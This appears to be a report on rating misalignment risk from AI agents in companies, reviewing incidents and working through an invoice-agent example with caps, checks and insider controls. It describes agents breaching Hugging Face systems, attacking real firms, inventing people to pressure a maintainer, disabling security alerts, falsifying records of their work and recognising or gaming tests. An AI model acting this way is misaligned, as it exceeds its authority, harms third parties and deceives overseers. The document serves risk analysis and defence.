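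OpenAI reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 of the workers that process datasets for Hugging Face, downloaded four private code repositories and gained administrator-level access to one group of servers. The software that enforced the ban on internet access had a flaw. The rule to use only the specified weakness existed only in the agents' instructions, along with a warning that other methods would fail. Nothing enforced the separation between agents. METR notes that the package store wasn't designed to hide one user's activity from another.

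Both investigations found that tasks without a solution contributed to the attack. OpenAI's tests included 898 tasks, of which no model has solved 198 (22%). These unsolved tasks made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Agents with such tasks started looking for ways to fool the scoring program. OpenAI describes the attack as an attempt to find the solutions, while METR concludes that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scoring program worked.

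The agents could have passed without attacking anyone, because within hours of setting up the board they had worked out how to generate the correct answers. They held back from using those answers because they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained them, but OpenAI's scorer made no such check. Expecting a check led them from a simple form of cheating to a much more harmful one. A company could see a smaller version of this if its invoice agent responded to a duplicate check by changing invoice numbers instead of asking for help.

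METR looked at 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack and found that more than 90% joined in. In their written reasoning, these agents acknowledged that the attack was outside their task but justified joining on the grounds that it would help the group's research into cheating.

METR's account has limits. Three researchers had six days at OpenAI and about 1,300 transcripts to examine, many of them millions of words or word fragments long, so they relied heavily on AI agents to read them. These agents ran GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, and the researchers couldn't rule out that the agents had misled them. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, although METR says the report notes any important removals.

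About 7% of the transcripts contained falsified records of what an agent had done. METR found only small trials of this technique and says it could have missed subtler ones. An auditor should therefore check the invoice agent's log against the bank's payment records, which the agent can't access.

### Damage to OpenAI's own systems

The same behaviour had already damaged the company that ran the agents. In May, an agent in a training run needed a file it couldn't reach, so it left notes in the package store asking other agents to upload it. Others found the notes and replied. By 26 May, some agents had got onto the internet through the store. Around that time, an internal team noticed the messages and instances of forbidden access.

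On 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym run made themselves administrators of the store. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day. On-call staff traced the activity to the test and advised that there was no need to stop it. Late on 4 July, the agents' heavy use of the store put it out of service.

OpenAI first responded much as in the "system failure" row of the earlier table of loss types, where the IT department looks for a fault and restarts the agent unchanged. Staff took the store offline, closed the route to administrator access and withdrew a login that many agents had shared. The tests resumed on 7 July, and a day later agents had found a new way out. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response hadn't understood the significance of the messages between agents.

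Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI made the connection only on 20 July, after agents had gained control of more of its own research systems and set off another alert. Responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and began rebuilding the affected systems. OpenAI reports no effect on customers' data.

OpenAI later found a likely source of the behaviour in its training. In one exercise, an agent had to publish a post with a particular time on it, but the form had no field for the time. The agent took full control of the machine and changed the time. The training system rewarded the result, which made similar behaviour more likely. OpenAI's review found that this kind of probing became more common during one training run that contributed to the main model in the attack. That is better evidence of misalignment than the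 attack alone, because it suggests that the model already had this tendency before the test. However, the evidence comes from OpenAI's own review, and how the behaviour arose in training was outside METR's remit.

Detection was much faster in a later incident. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* describes a training run on 20 September in which an agent got through a gap in its network restrictions and contacted a public chatbot. Monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes, but OpenAI took about two and a half hours more to stop the run. An invoice agent that spread 100 payments of $4,900 over an eight-hour day would send about $150,000 in those two and a half hours. A $25,000 cap in the payment service would stop it after five payments, in less than half an hour, without anyone responding to an alert.

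### Tests with an open internet connection

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to look for similar behaviour in its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 runs. In six of them, its models had broken into the systems of three real organisations.

The agents' task was to find a piece of secret information on another machine in a fictional network. They could choose their own methods, and the prompt did not limit where they could look or forbid them to use the internet. The prompt described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular, had left the connection open, and no software blocked its use.

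The three models reacted differently to signs that their targets were real:

| Model | What it did | Response to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Took credentials from one company and reached several hundred rows of its data, over four runs | Recognised in every run that the system was real, and continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems, then used credentials stolen from one of them | Considered the possibility, then decided it was in a simulation |
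| Internal test model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Concluded that the target was real, and stopped |

Nobody noticed the three incidents at the time. Anthropic found them in late July by reading old transcripts, and the earliest dated from April. The two organisations it had reached by the time it published its account hadn't detected anything. Anthropic finds it somewhat encouraging that the newest model stopped itself, but the models can't be compared on this evidence because each incident involved a different task.

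The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, deliberately gave its agents internet access. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. The agents worked alone, with the developers' filters off, and could download tools from the internet. AISI hadn't told them to leave real people and organisations alone, because it hadn't thought this necessary for models with safety training.

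In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 actions that went beyond the exercise. In the worst sequence, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer to accept it. A human maintainer refused. AISI has found no resulting harm, but says that in several cases only human vigilance kept the agents from succeeding.

Two of the 19 actions came from a single run of GPT-5.6 Sol, and the other 17 came from Mythos 5. That gives these rates of runs with at least one such action:

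Mythos 5: 9 of 43 runs ≈ 21%

GPT-5.6 Sol: 1 of 35 runs ≈ 3%

The difference may partly reflect the task. Some prompts wrongly led the agent to believe it couldn't succeed without leaving the exercise. But AISI also saw the behaviour in runs where the agent had everything it needed.

AISI discovered the problem on 28 July, when its security team noticed data leaving through a network that hides the origin of traffic. Staff stopped every run within an hour of the alert. The agents had been taking such actions since 25 July, and the tests had no live monitoring.

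### When the agent knows the limit

A clear prohibition might have prevented some of this, and AISI later tried one in a simulation with GPT-6 Astra, before OpenAI released the model in September 2026. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that Astra completed an unsanctioned attack on simulated software suppliers in 29.2% of runs. The rate was 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5, which AISI tested on a smaller set.

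In some runs, Astra carried on after AISI told it that anything not on the list of permitted targets was out of bounds. In its reasoning, Astra sometimes acknowledged the limit and then argued that the action was harmless or that nobody had explicitly forbidden it. The attacks harmed no one, and OpenAI's usual safeguards were off. AISI accepts that Astra may have behaved differently because it recognised the simulation.

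OpenAI had reported the opposite, that Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. Both results could be right, since a model may improve on most tasks and get worse at a particular kind of hacking exercise. But a deployer couldn't safely assume from OpenAI's general result that the newer model was better for every job.

OpenAI's tests of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, were closer to everyday use. The company planned to release the model in ChatGPT and its coding agent, Codex, in October. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that OpenAI cancelled the launch because the model tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back, and in some tests gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done. Mint also reports that the model sometimes used external tools when this was unsafe.

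The limit in these tests was what the user had permitted. The press accounts don't make clear whether software could have blocked the unauthorised steps, and they give no failure rates. The model had become less likely to give up before finishing a job, but the accounts describe a likely trade-off, as OpenAI has trouble making a model persistent without also making it more willing to overstep. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* notes that the company still has to investigate what caused the decline.

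The main lesson for deployers is that an upgrade can make an agent better at its work but less likely to stay within its limits. If the invented company compared two models only by how many invoices they cleared, it might prefer the one that splits bills.

### The gym booking

The clearest case from ordinary use had much lower stakes. In August 2026, ABC News in Australia reported that somebody's AI assistant had changed a gym's booking system without approval. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026) published a notice about it the next day. The assistant booked classes further ahead than the gym allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and couldn't undo the removal.

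The user had asked for the result but hadn't approved the method, which the assistant had enough autonomy to choose by itself. The assistant should have had only one customer's privileges, which shouldn't include changing another customer's place in the queue. The gym's system probably enforced its rules poorly, although ASD doesn't explain how the assistant got past them or who noticed.

ASD calls this specification gaming, a risk it and its partner agencies had warned about in their May guidance. The person who lost the place on the waiting list had never agreed to deal with an agent. The user lost nothing, so a risk assessment that counted only the user's losses would have left out the harm to that person.

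### Sorting out the causes

The earlier test for separating error from misalignment was whether the failure would still have happened if the agent had read everything correctly. It sorts some of these cases better than others:

| Case | Limit | Most likely cause | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blackmail in a simulated company | Unstated, or stated in the prompt | Misalignment | Whether it would happen in a less contrived setting |
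| Hugging Face breach | Partly enforced, with flaws | Misalignment, made worse by impossible tasks and weak isolation | How much each contributed |
| Anthropic's internal test model | False statement that there was no internet | Poor configuration | Why it took so long to stop |
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | The same | Poor configuration and error | Whether better information would have stopped it |
| Anthropic's Opus 4.7 | The same | Poor configuration, then possibly misalignment | Why it continued |
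| AISI's 10 runs | Neither enforced nor stated | Mixed | When the agents knew that their targets were real |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | The user's permission | Misalignment | What in its training caused the change |
| Gym booking | The gym's rules | Misalignment | Whether the assistant understood the effect on the other customer |

No human attacker directed the agents in any of these cases, but the Hugging Face breach partly resembled prompt injection. Agents that reached the message board found requests and assignments from other agents, and METR says they may have treated these as instructions. OpenAI had trained its models to cooperate with other agents through an official tool, which may have made them more willing to comply. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) still calls the agents' actions misaligned with the goals of their tasks. That seems right, since the agents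 that started the board had received no such requests.

Anthropic regards its own incidents as closer to an operational failure than to misalignment, because the models had been told something false and it saw no sign that they were pursuing their own goals. This view fits the internal test model, which stopped when it had correct information, better than it fits Opus 4.7. In describing the Opus 4.7 incident, Anthropic says the model explained the real company away as part of the exercise in two of the four runs, but in its later analysis it gives the same explanation for every run in which a model knew the system was real and continued. If the explanation holds for only two runs, the other two look more like misalignment.

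Mythos 5 is harder to classify. Early in its reasoning, it wrote that publishing the package on the real internet would be wrong. It then decided that the internet was fake on weak grounds, one of which was that the computers showed a date in 2026. A person who reasoned this way might have made an honest mistake or wanted a reason to continue. The transcript alone isn't enough to tell which description fits the model better.

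AISI reaches no firm conclusion about its agents either. It found mixed evidence on whether they thought they were acting in a fictional setting. AISI also left the agents with open internet access and did not instruct them to stay off it, so a company that copied this setup would have a configuration problem even with a well-behaved model.

### From the laboratory to a company

The breach rates from these tests don't apply directly to a company's agents. Most of the tests asked the agent to break into something, which an agent that processes invoices never has to do. OpenAI also gave some agents far more computing effort than its commercial products allow, and found that agents became more likely to join the message board as that effort increased. According to METR, about 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release.

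The missing safeguards also matter. OpenAI repeated the test with the instructions and software that surround its commercial models, and found that the tendency to attack outside systems could fall by a factor of more than 100. It also ran its automatic reviewer on records of the incident and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions. Anthropic likewise says that the safeguards on its public models would have blocked what its agents did.

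These are developers' claims about their own products, and OpenAI describes its experiments as preliminary. METR thought it likely that the filters would have blocked many of the actions in the attack, but didn't test them. A company that builds its own agent on a rented model may lack some of the protection in the developer's finished product. A hundredfold reduction also isn't always enough. If an agent overstepped in one run out of 20 without safeguards, it would still do so in one out of 2,000 with them. An agent that handles 2,000 invoices a month would then overstep about once a month.

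Other features of the tests are common in offices. In the first incident in OpenAI's account, which began on 8 May, an agent in training had to fill in a spreadsheet using documents on Google Drive, but it had no internet access. It tried to break through the package store to reach the documents instead of reporting that the task was impossible. An invoice agent could face a similar obstacle if somebody deleted a purchase order on the last day of the month.

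A business agent may also need less skill to cause harm. The Hugging Face attackers had to find unknown flaws before they could reach anything valuable, but the invoice agent starts with a connection to the bank. It can split a bill into two payments with the tool the company gave it, and both would appear ordinary to a filter designed to detect hacking.

Nobody knows how often agents overstep in ordinary business use. AISI saw no clear sign of similar activity outside tests, but the gym booking came to light two weeks after AISI's own incident. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped from test environments or faked results. That count has no denominator, so it can't give a rate, and it leaves out cases that nobody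 noticed or reported. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler sensibly argues that the first two disclosures, from OpenAI and Anthropic, don't establish an industry pattern, but that companies can no longer treat the risk as hypothetical.

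## Why the ratings miss misalignment risk

A company could respond to these incidents by adding misalignment to its risk register and rating it like any other risk. The rating would rest on five assumptions: that tests show how likely a failure is, that likelihood doesn't depend on impact, that agents fail separately, that an agent has only the permissions the company gave it, and that more autonomy means more danger. These assumptions work well enough for duplicate payments but less well for an agent that splits bills to save time.

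### What a clean test proves

Suppose the company runs the invoice agent 1,000 times in a test copy of its systems. Each run contains one large invoice, a deadline and a slow approver, and the agent never splits a bill. By the 3/n rule, the company can be 95% confident that the true rate is below

3 ÷ 1,000 = 0.3% per run

The agent makes 1,840 payments a month without approval. If it misbehaved at that rate, the result would be

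0.3% × 1,840 ≈ 5.5 bad payments a month

A perfect test result therefore still allows five or six bad payments a month. The company can fix this part of the problem by testing more. After 10,000 clean runs, the limit would be about one bad payment every two months.

More runs don't help if the agent behaves differently in tests and in real use. Suppose it recognises 900 of the 1,000 runs as tests and never splits a bill in those. Only the other 100 runs provide evidence about real use, so the limit rises to 3 ÷ 100 = 3%, or about 55 bad payments a month. If the agent recognises every test, the 1,000 runs set no limit.

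### Evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) distinguishes between recognising a test, saying so and acting on it. Evaluation awareness makes a test result misleading only if the model acts on it, and acting on it is the hardest of the three to measure.

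Many AI models can now tell tests from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models 746 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. The score is the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each did better than their predecessors. Because the models were asked directly, the scores don't show how often they consider whether they are being tested when nobody asks. Switching to another country's models probably wouldn't help for long. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the American level in a few months.

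How often models mention a test varies widely. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites one evaluation in which Claude Opus 4.7 did so in roughly 9% of transcripts, while *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found such remarks extremely rare and warns that models may recognise a test without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) supports that warning. It found internal signals in six models that separated test prompts from ordinary ones, but at least 93.9% of each model's responses to test prompts gave no sign of this distinction. A company therefore can't conclude that its agent failed to recognise a test just because the word "test" doesn't appear in the log.

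The evidence on whether models act on this recognition is mixed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites research in which models' remarks about being in a test had little effect on their behaviour. But a small experiment in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) found a large effect in a newer model. When the prompt included an extra line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, Claude Fable 5.2 took an improper shortcut in 7% of runs instead of 34%. For Fable 5.1, the rate fell only from 57% to 53%. The results come from a single task, and the author calls them very tentative.

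Models can also behave worse in a test than in real work. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes a study by Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen that compared whether six models respected warnings in a test and in similar situations in real coding work. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. They mentioned being in a test in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones.

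The models' success rate depended heavily on what they thought the test measured. They succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly guessed that it was about respecting warnings, but only 22.8% when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions, perhaps because they took the warning for an attack. The tests only approximately matched real cases. Still, the study suggests that a company can't correct for evaluation awareness by assuming that its agent is always a bit worse than it looks in tests.

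A perfect score is especially hard to interpret. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test, based on the Hugging Face incident, that checks whether a model goes beyond its authorised target when given a difficult or impossible task. Without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases and Astra in none. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that the test was contrived and that Astra reasoned about its grading in at least half of the cases. OpenAI calls such reasoning "metagaming" and points out that it isn't harmful in itself.

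Astra may be better behaved, or it may have recognized that it was being tested. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) now warns that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings, a point the company expanded six days after publication.

Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator who declined to assess the alignment of an advanced model because its outputs so often included statements that it was being tested. A company's risk assessor usually can't decline, because they have to enter a likelihood on the form.

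The best reply is that the company can observe real work. It can compare each month's payments with the purchase orders and bank statement, and because the payments are real, there is no simulation for the agent to recognise. This works well for split invoices, which leave a trace, although the company may already have lost money by the time it finds one. It works less well if the agent knows what the company checks. According to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic's 2026 Risk Report warns that models may understand both their tests and their monitoring better than researchers believe.

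### When access changes the likelihood

Companies often estimate likelihood and impact separately. Suppose the company first measures how often the invoice agent acts outside its authority when it can only draft payments. It finds a rate of 1 in 10,000 invoices, and each case wastes about $5 of a clerk's time. The company then adds the payment tool. It raises its estimate of the damage to $500 per case, as it should, but keeps the old likelihood. If the payment tool has in fact raised the likelihood to 1 in 100, the figures for 2,000 invoices a month are:

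| Situation | Likelihood per invoice | Loss per case | Expected loss per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafts only, as measured | 1 in 10,000 | $5 | $1 |
| With the payment tool, as estimated | 1 in 10,000 | $500 | $100 |
| With the payment tool, in reality | 1 in 100 | $500 | $10,000 |

The company would approve the agent because the estimated loss of $100 is well within the board's monthly limit of $1,000. The real expected loss is $10,000, ten times the limit. Multiplying likelihood by impact is still correct, but both have to be estimated for an agent with the same access.

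Wider access plausibly makes misaligned behaviour more likely, because an agent without a payment tool can't split a payment, and every extra tool offers another way around an obstacle. Liu and colleagues cite an argument that harm becomes both more likely and more severe as a system gains agency, but they don't measure the effect of access. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which agents with harmless tasks exploited vulnerabilities and disabled security defences when they met obstacles, but that research doesn't compare agents with more and less access.

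Restricting access can also backfire. The OpenAI agent that had to fill in a spreadsheet tried to break through the package store because it had no internet access. The hundredfold increase in the example is therefore an illustration, and the real effect could be a much smaller increase or even a decrease.

A careful company can avoid most of this problem by re-estimating the likelihood whenever it changes the agent's access. The staged plan for the invoice agent does this, since each stage needs its own count of clean payments. The company only has to avoid counting 3,000 clean drafts as evidence about an agent that can make payments.

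### One fault in many agents

A common-cause failure happens when one fault makes many parts of a system fail together. Suppose a larger company has 200 agents, each with a 0.1% chance of a serious failure in a year, and each failure costs $25,000. If the agents fail independently, the chance of at least one failure is

1 − 0.999²⁰⁰ ≈ 18%

If a shared fault makes them all fail together, there is a 0.1% chance of 200 failures and otherwise there are none. The averages are the same, but the worst cases are very different:

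| | Agents fail independently | All agents fail together |
|---|---|---|
| Expected failures per year | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Expected loss per year | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| Chance of at least one failure | 18% | 0.1% |
| Loss with about a 1-in-1,000 chance | $75,000 or more | $5 million |

The company can't use its 200 ratings to tell these situations apart, because each rating describes one agent and would be the same in both. Real companies are somewhere in between. Agents that run on the same language model may share a harmful tendency, but it won't cause damage everywhere because their tools and instructions differ. Agents can also influence one another, as the Hugging Face attackers did through their message board.

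Shared faults weaken controls too. Suppose the invoice agent proposes a bad payment once in 100 invoices, and a second agent reviews every payment and misses one bad payment in ten. If their mistakes are unrelated, one bad payment in 1,000 invoices gets through. If the reviewer has the same blind spots, it could be as many as one in 100. Gekker and colleagues therefore advise against relying mainly on agents to review each other, since agents trained on similar data are likely to make similar mistakes. (Some of them work for companies that sell AI security testing or agent monitoring, which the paper discloses.)

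This advice conflicts with guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, which suggests approval by several agents for moderate-stakes actions and adds a human only when the stakes are high. Approval by several agents is safer if they use different models and see different information. Developers who use AI to test AI have a similar problem. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* objects that the model's evaluators were largely models from its own family, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions.

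Sharing a model also has advantages, because the company can learn about all 200 agents from one set of tests and may be able to repair them all with one update. Buying from several developers would cost more and might not help much if their models learned from similar data. A shared model may well be the right choice, but the company should choose it knowing that it could lose $5 million at once. Banks already look for shared dependencies like this one when they assess aggregate risk.

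### Permissions the company never gave

A privilege rating starts from the access the company granted. Suppose a clerk once emailed a colleague the administrator password for the payment service, and the invoice agent can read that email. The agent could use the password to remove its own $25,000 daily cap, and the company's records would still show the cap.

OpenAI has found behaviour of this kind by giving auditing agents a lot of computing power to search for failures in its models. According to Infobae, the agents found models that used other people's credentials to finish a task, removed validation checks that were in their way, and tried to leave an isolated environment to recover lost data. The report doesn't give rates, and the auditors were looking for failures, so these cases can't be used to estimate how common the behaviour is.

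A partial solution is to rate effective privilege instead. The company would then search the mailbox for passwords and change any it found. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also want to ban agents from changing their own privileges. These measures deal with routes that somebody can find in advance, so they would not have covered the unknown flaw in OpenAI's package store.

How far an agent can exceed its permissions also depends on its skill. A weak model might do nothing with a flaw that a strong one could use to take over the server. If a vendor upgrades the model, the agent's effective privilege may increase even though its permissions stay the same. None of the twelve dimensions in ARC measures technical skill. ExxonMobil rates capability, but it uses the rating to limit autonomy, not to reassess what the agent could reach.

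### What the autonomy level leaves out

Suppose the company compares two invoice agents that have the same tools and must ask for approval above $5,000. When a purchase order is missing, one agent stops and reports it, while the other looks for a way to pay anyway. Both are rated L4 for autonomy because that scale is based on the user's role. Their ARC scores could also be identical, since no dimension covers an agent's goals or what it will do to achieve them.

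Models seem to differ in this respect. In OpenAI's test, the gap between GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra was 48 percentage points, though evaluation awareness may explain part of it. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5 sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals, and that its internal activity indicates it represents these actions as transgressive. A company choosing a model would want to know this, but couldn't learn it from the autonomy level.

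The scale can be defended because it measures what an agent has the opportunity to do. An honest clerk and a thief with the same keys can open the same doors, and a company can control the keys more easily than the character of whoever holds them. An agent's aims are even harder to rate than a person's character. Its written reasoning may help, but OpenAI found Astra less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to write down incriminating information. Astra could also evade some of OpenAI's monitors when instructed to try in tests. Autonomy levels don't solve this problem, but it would be unreasonable to reject them for that.

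Lower autonomy reduces the danger from a misaligned agent if the person approving its actions has accurate information, which isn't guaranteed. When peralice looked at some of Fable 5.2's work, the numbers the model reported using differed slightly from those in its code. If the invoice agent described a payment inaccurately, the reviewer might approve it when they would otherwise have refused. The company would then have a record of approval for a decision the agent had in effect made alone.

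### The case for hard limits

A security engineer could accept all these objections and still argue that misalignment doesn't need a category of its own. The payment service refuses to send more than $25,000 a day without approval, whether the request comes from a mistaken agent, a misaligned one or one under a fraudster's control. The most the company can lose through unapproved payments is

greatest loss = daily cap × number of days before someone stops the agent

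If staff compare the payments with the bank statement every morning and stop the agent as soon as they find a problem, the loss should be $25,000, or perhaps $50,000 if they miss it the first time. The company doesn't need to know how likely misalignment is. Evaluation awareness doesn't matter either, because the service refuses the payment whether or not the agent believes it is being tested.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners support this view, writing that an agent's privileges "directly determine" how much risk it can introduce. Gekker and colleagues also emphasize controls outside the model, though they want a risk framework specifically for agents.

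The argument is strongest when the agent can't change the limit, the limit covers every route to the same harm, and software can measure the harm. A cap on the whole bank account can meet all three requirements. The company could also ask for formal verification, a mathematical proof that a program follows a stated rule under all the conditions the proof covers. The rule "unapproved payments never exceed $25,000 a day" is precise enough to be a candidate for such a proof, unlike "the agent acts in the company's interest." Gekker and colleagues say that formal verification can secure a substantial part of a system but can't remove every risk.

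The engineer is mostly right about the invoice agent's payments. A company that can afford only one improvement should probably put the cap in the payment service rather than study the agent's motives.

### Where hard limits fail

Some limits restrict an agent less than they appear to, as OpenAI found with its ban on internet access. The agent may also be able to interfere with a control. Infobae describes an internal case in which a user told an OpenAI agent not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service. The agent took this to include monitoring notifications and switched off security alerts. The company can't rely on the morning check in the formula if the agent can stop the results from reaching anyone.

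An agent can also do harm without exceeding any limit. The invoice agent's cap has to be high enough to cover an ordinary day's payments, and the payment total doesn't show whether the money went to the right suppliers.

Limits on privilege offer even less protection when the harm comes from advice. Suppose the company tells a recruitment agent to fill vacancies quickly, and the agent ranks applicants by how soon they are likely to accept an offer instead of how well they would do the job. The agent only reads applications and writes a list, so there is hardly any privilege left to remove, and a spending cap would not prevent the harm. A manager makes the final decision but may never look at the applicants near the bottom of the list.

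The same gap exists when many agents run at once. A company-wide cap can limit the total spending of 200 agents, but it wouldn't help if a shared fault made 50 of them give bad advice on the same day.

Finally, the company has to decide how tight each limit should be. Suppose it considers lowering the invoice agent's daily cap from $25,000 to $2,500. The agent could then make about ten average payments a day, and the other 1,630 a month would go to a person. At three minutes each, reviewing them would take about 82 hours. If that time costs $30 an hour, the lower cap costs nearly $2,450 a month and saves at most $22,500 if the agent has one bad day. Leaving aside any ordinary errors that the extra reviews catch, the lower cap is worth its cost only if the monthly chance of such a day is above

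$2,450 ÷ $22,500 ≈ 11%

A manager should keep the higher payment cap if they think the chance of misalignment is 1%, but lower it if they think the chance is 20%. Hard limits make the company less dependent on this estimate, but the company still needs it to choose the limit. Clean test results can provide the estimate only if the agent behaves the same way when the payments are real.

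## Adding misalignment to an enterprise framework

A company can estimate how much misbehavior by its agents could cost even if it can't estimate how likely that misbehavior is. It can also limit its dependence on any one model, guard against its agents as it would against dishonest staff, and ask developers for evidence. All of these additions take time or money and leave gaps.

### Rating by the worst reachable loss

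Suppose the invented company grows to ten subsidiaries, each with its own bank account and its own invoice agent. All ten agents run on the same language model, and each has the $25,000 daily cap on unapproved payments. Staff compare the payments with the bank statements every five working days. If a shared fault made all the agents misbehave just after a check, the company could lose

10 agents × $25,000 a day × 5 days = $1.25 million

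This is the worst reachable loss, the most the agents could cost before somebody stops them. As with a single agent, calculating it doesn't require a likelihood. If the board will accept at most $500,000 from a single failure, the company has two simple ways to meet the limit:

| Daily cap per agent | Time between checks | Worst reachable loss | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| $25,000 | 5 working days | $1.25 million | None beyond current work |
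| $25,000 | 2 working days | $500,000 | More frequent checks |
| $10,000 | 5 working days | $500,000 | More than half of ordinary payments need a person |

Checking more often costs much less than lowering the cap. If each check takes four hours, checking every two days instead of every five adds about 25 hours a month, or roughly $750 at $30 an hour. With the lower cap, each agent could pay only $210,000 of its usual $460,000 a month by itself. The other $250,000 is about 1,000 payments per agent, and reviewing them for all ten agents would take 500 hours and cost $15,000 a month.

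*AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) recommends setting thresholds for unacceptable risk and tracking important risks even if they can't be measured yet. It also recommends looking for failures that could happen together in several high-stakes uses. This advice is mainly for developers, but a deployer could apply it by, for example, limiting the worst reachable loss.

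The figure is accurate only if the company knows what its agents can reach. If the agent that updates suppliers' bank details served all ten subsidiaries, an attacker or a fault could redirect the large payments that people approve as well as the small ones. More than $60,000 a day would then be at risk in each subsidiary, and even with checks every two days the worst loss would exceed $1.2 million. The company could also lose $1 million if the agents can pay every day of the week and four days pass between a check on Thursday evening and the next on Monday evening.

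A worst-loss rating also doesn't reflect how careful a model is. Two agents with the same cap get the same figure even if one has never overstepped, so the company still needs expected losses to choose between them. For non-financial harm, the company can count people affected instead of dollars. A recruitment agent that ranks 200 applicants each working day and is reviewed weekly could treat 1,000 people unfairly before anyone noticed.

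### Limiting exposure to one model

Banks limit how much they can lose if a single borrower or trading partner fails to pay. A company can treat a language model the same way by adding up the worst losses that each agent running on it could cause and capping the total. This guards against common-cause failure, in which one flaw in the model makes many agents fail at once.

Suppose the company checks its invoice agents every two days, so together they could lose $500,000 between checks. A purchasing agent on the same model could lose another $120,000. Each figure is acceptable alone, but the $620,000 total is above the board's limit. The company could move the purchasing agent to a different model, or lower its spending cap to zero and have a person approve its orders.

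The company could also keep checking every five days and divide the invoice agents among several models. Each agent could lose $125,000 between checks, so each model could run at most four agents, and the company would need three models. If each model had a 1% chance of a serious fault in a year, using three would raise the chance of at least one fault to almost 3%. The average loss would stay the same, but the largest loss from one fault would fall from $1.25 million to $500,000.

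Using three models also means that evidence from real work builds up more slowly for each one. If all ten agents run on one model, a clean month covers 18,400 unreviewed payments, and the 3/n rule gives an upper limit of about 0.016% on the rate of unauthorised payments. A model that runs only three of the agents makes 5,520 payments, which raises the limit to about 0.054%. For a company this size, more frequent checks look like a better choice than three models.

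A company can apply the limit only if it knows which model each product uses, and products from different software makers may use the same one. Different models can also share weaknesses, so a company with a lot at stake could set a second limit for each model developer and a third for all its agents together.

### Treating the agent as a possible insider

An insider threat is someone who uses access the organisation gave them to do harm. Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit that works on risks from advanced technology, applied this idea to agents in its response to NIST's consultation. An agent could gather data, credentials and influence through steps that are each permitted. The ability to navigate an organisation would also help it evade the organisation's monitoring.

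Security specialists take the possibility seriously. Gekker and colleagues asked more than 20 industry leaders, officials and other experts to rank priorities for AI security. Research on how an AI system might attack the infrastructure it runs on ranked fifth for cost-effectiveness, one place below a risk management framework for agents. The ranking reflects expert opinion and doesn't measure how often such attacks happen.

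The obvious insider control for the invoice agent is to restore the segregation of duties that the company gave up when it gave one agent three jobs. The agent could keep matching invoices while ordinary software wrote the ledger entries and a clerk released each day's payments from a list. At 20 minutes a list, the clerk's work would take about 70 hours a month across the ten subsidiaries and cost $2,100. The list should come from the purchase orders and the payment service, because a clerk who reads only the agent's summary adds little protection.

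Some banks require employees in sensitive jobs to take two consecutive weeks off, because a fraud that needs daily attention may be discovered while the person committing it is away. The company could switch each agent off for two weeks a year and give its work to a clerk or to an agent that runs on a different model. The replacement might flag a half-paid order that the usual agent had been leaving alone. The company would also learn whether it can pay its suppliers without the agent.

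The comparison with employees fails in several ways:

- **Copies.** Two clerks usually have to agree on a fraud, but two agents on the same model may act alike without planning anything together.
- **Motive.** An agent that splits an invoice gains nothing that fraud investigators could trace.
- **Track record.** An employee with ten good years is still the same person tomorrow, but a vendor can replace an agent's model overnight.
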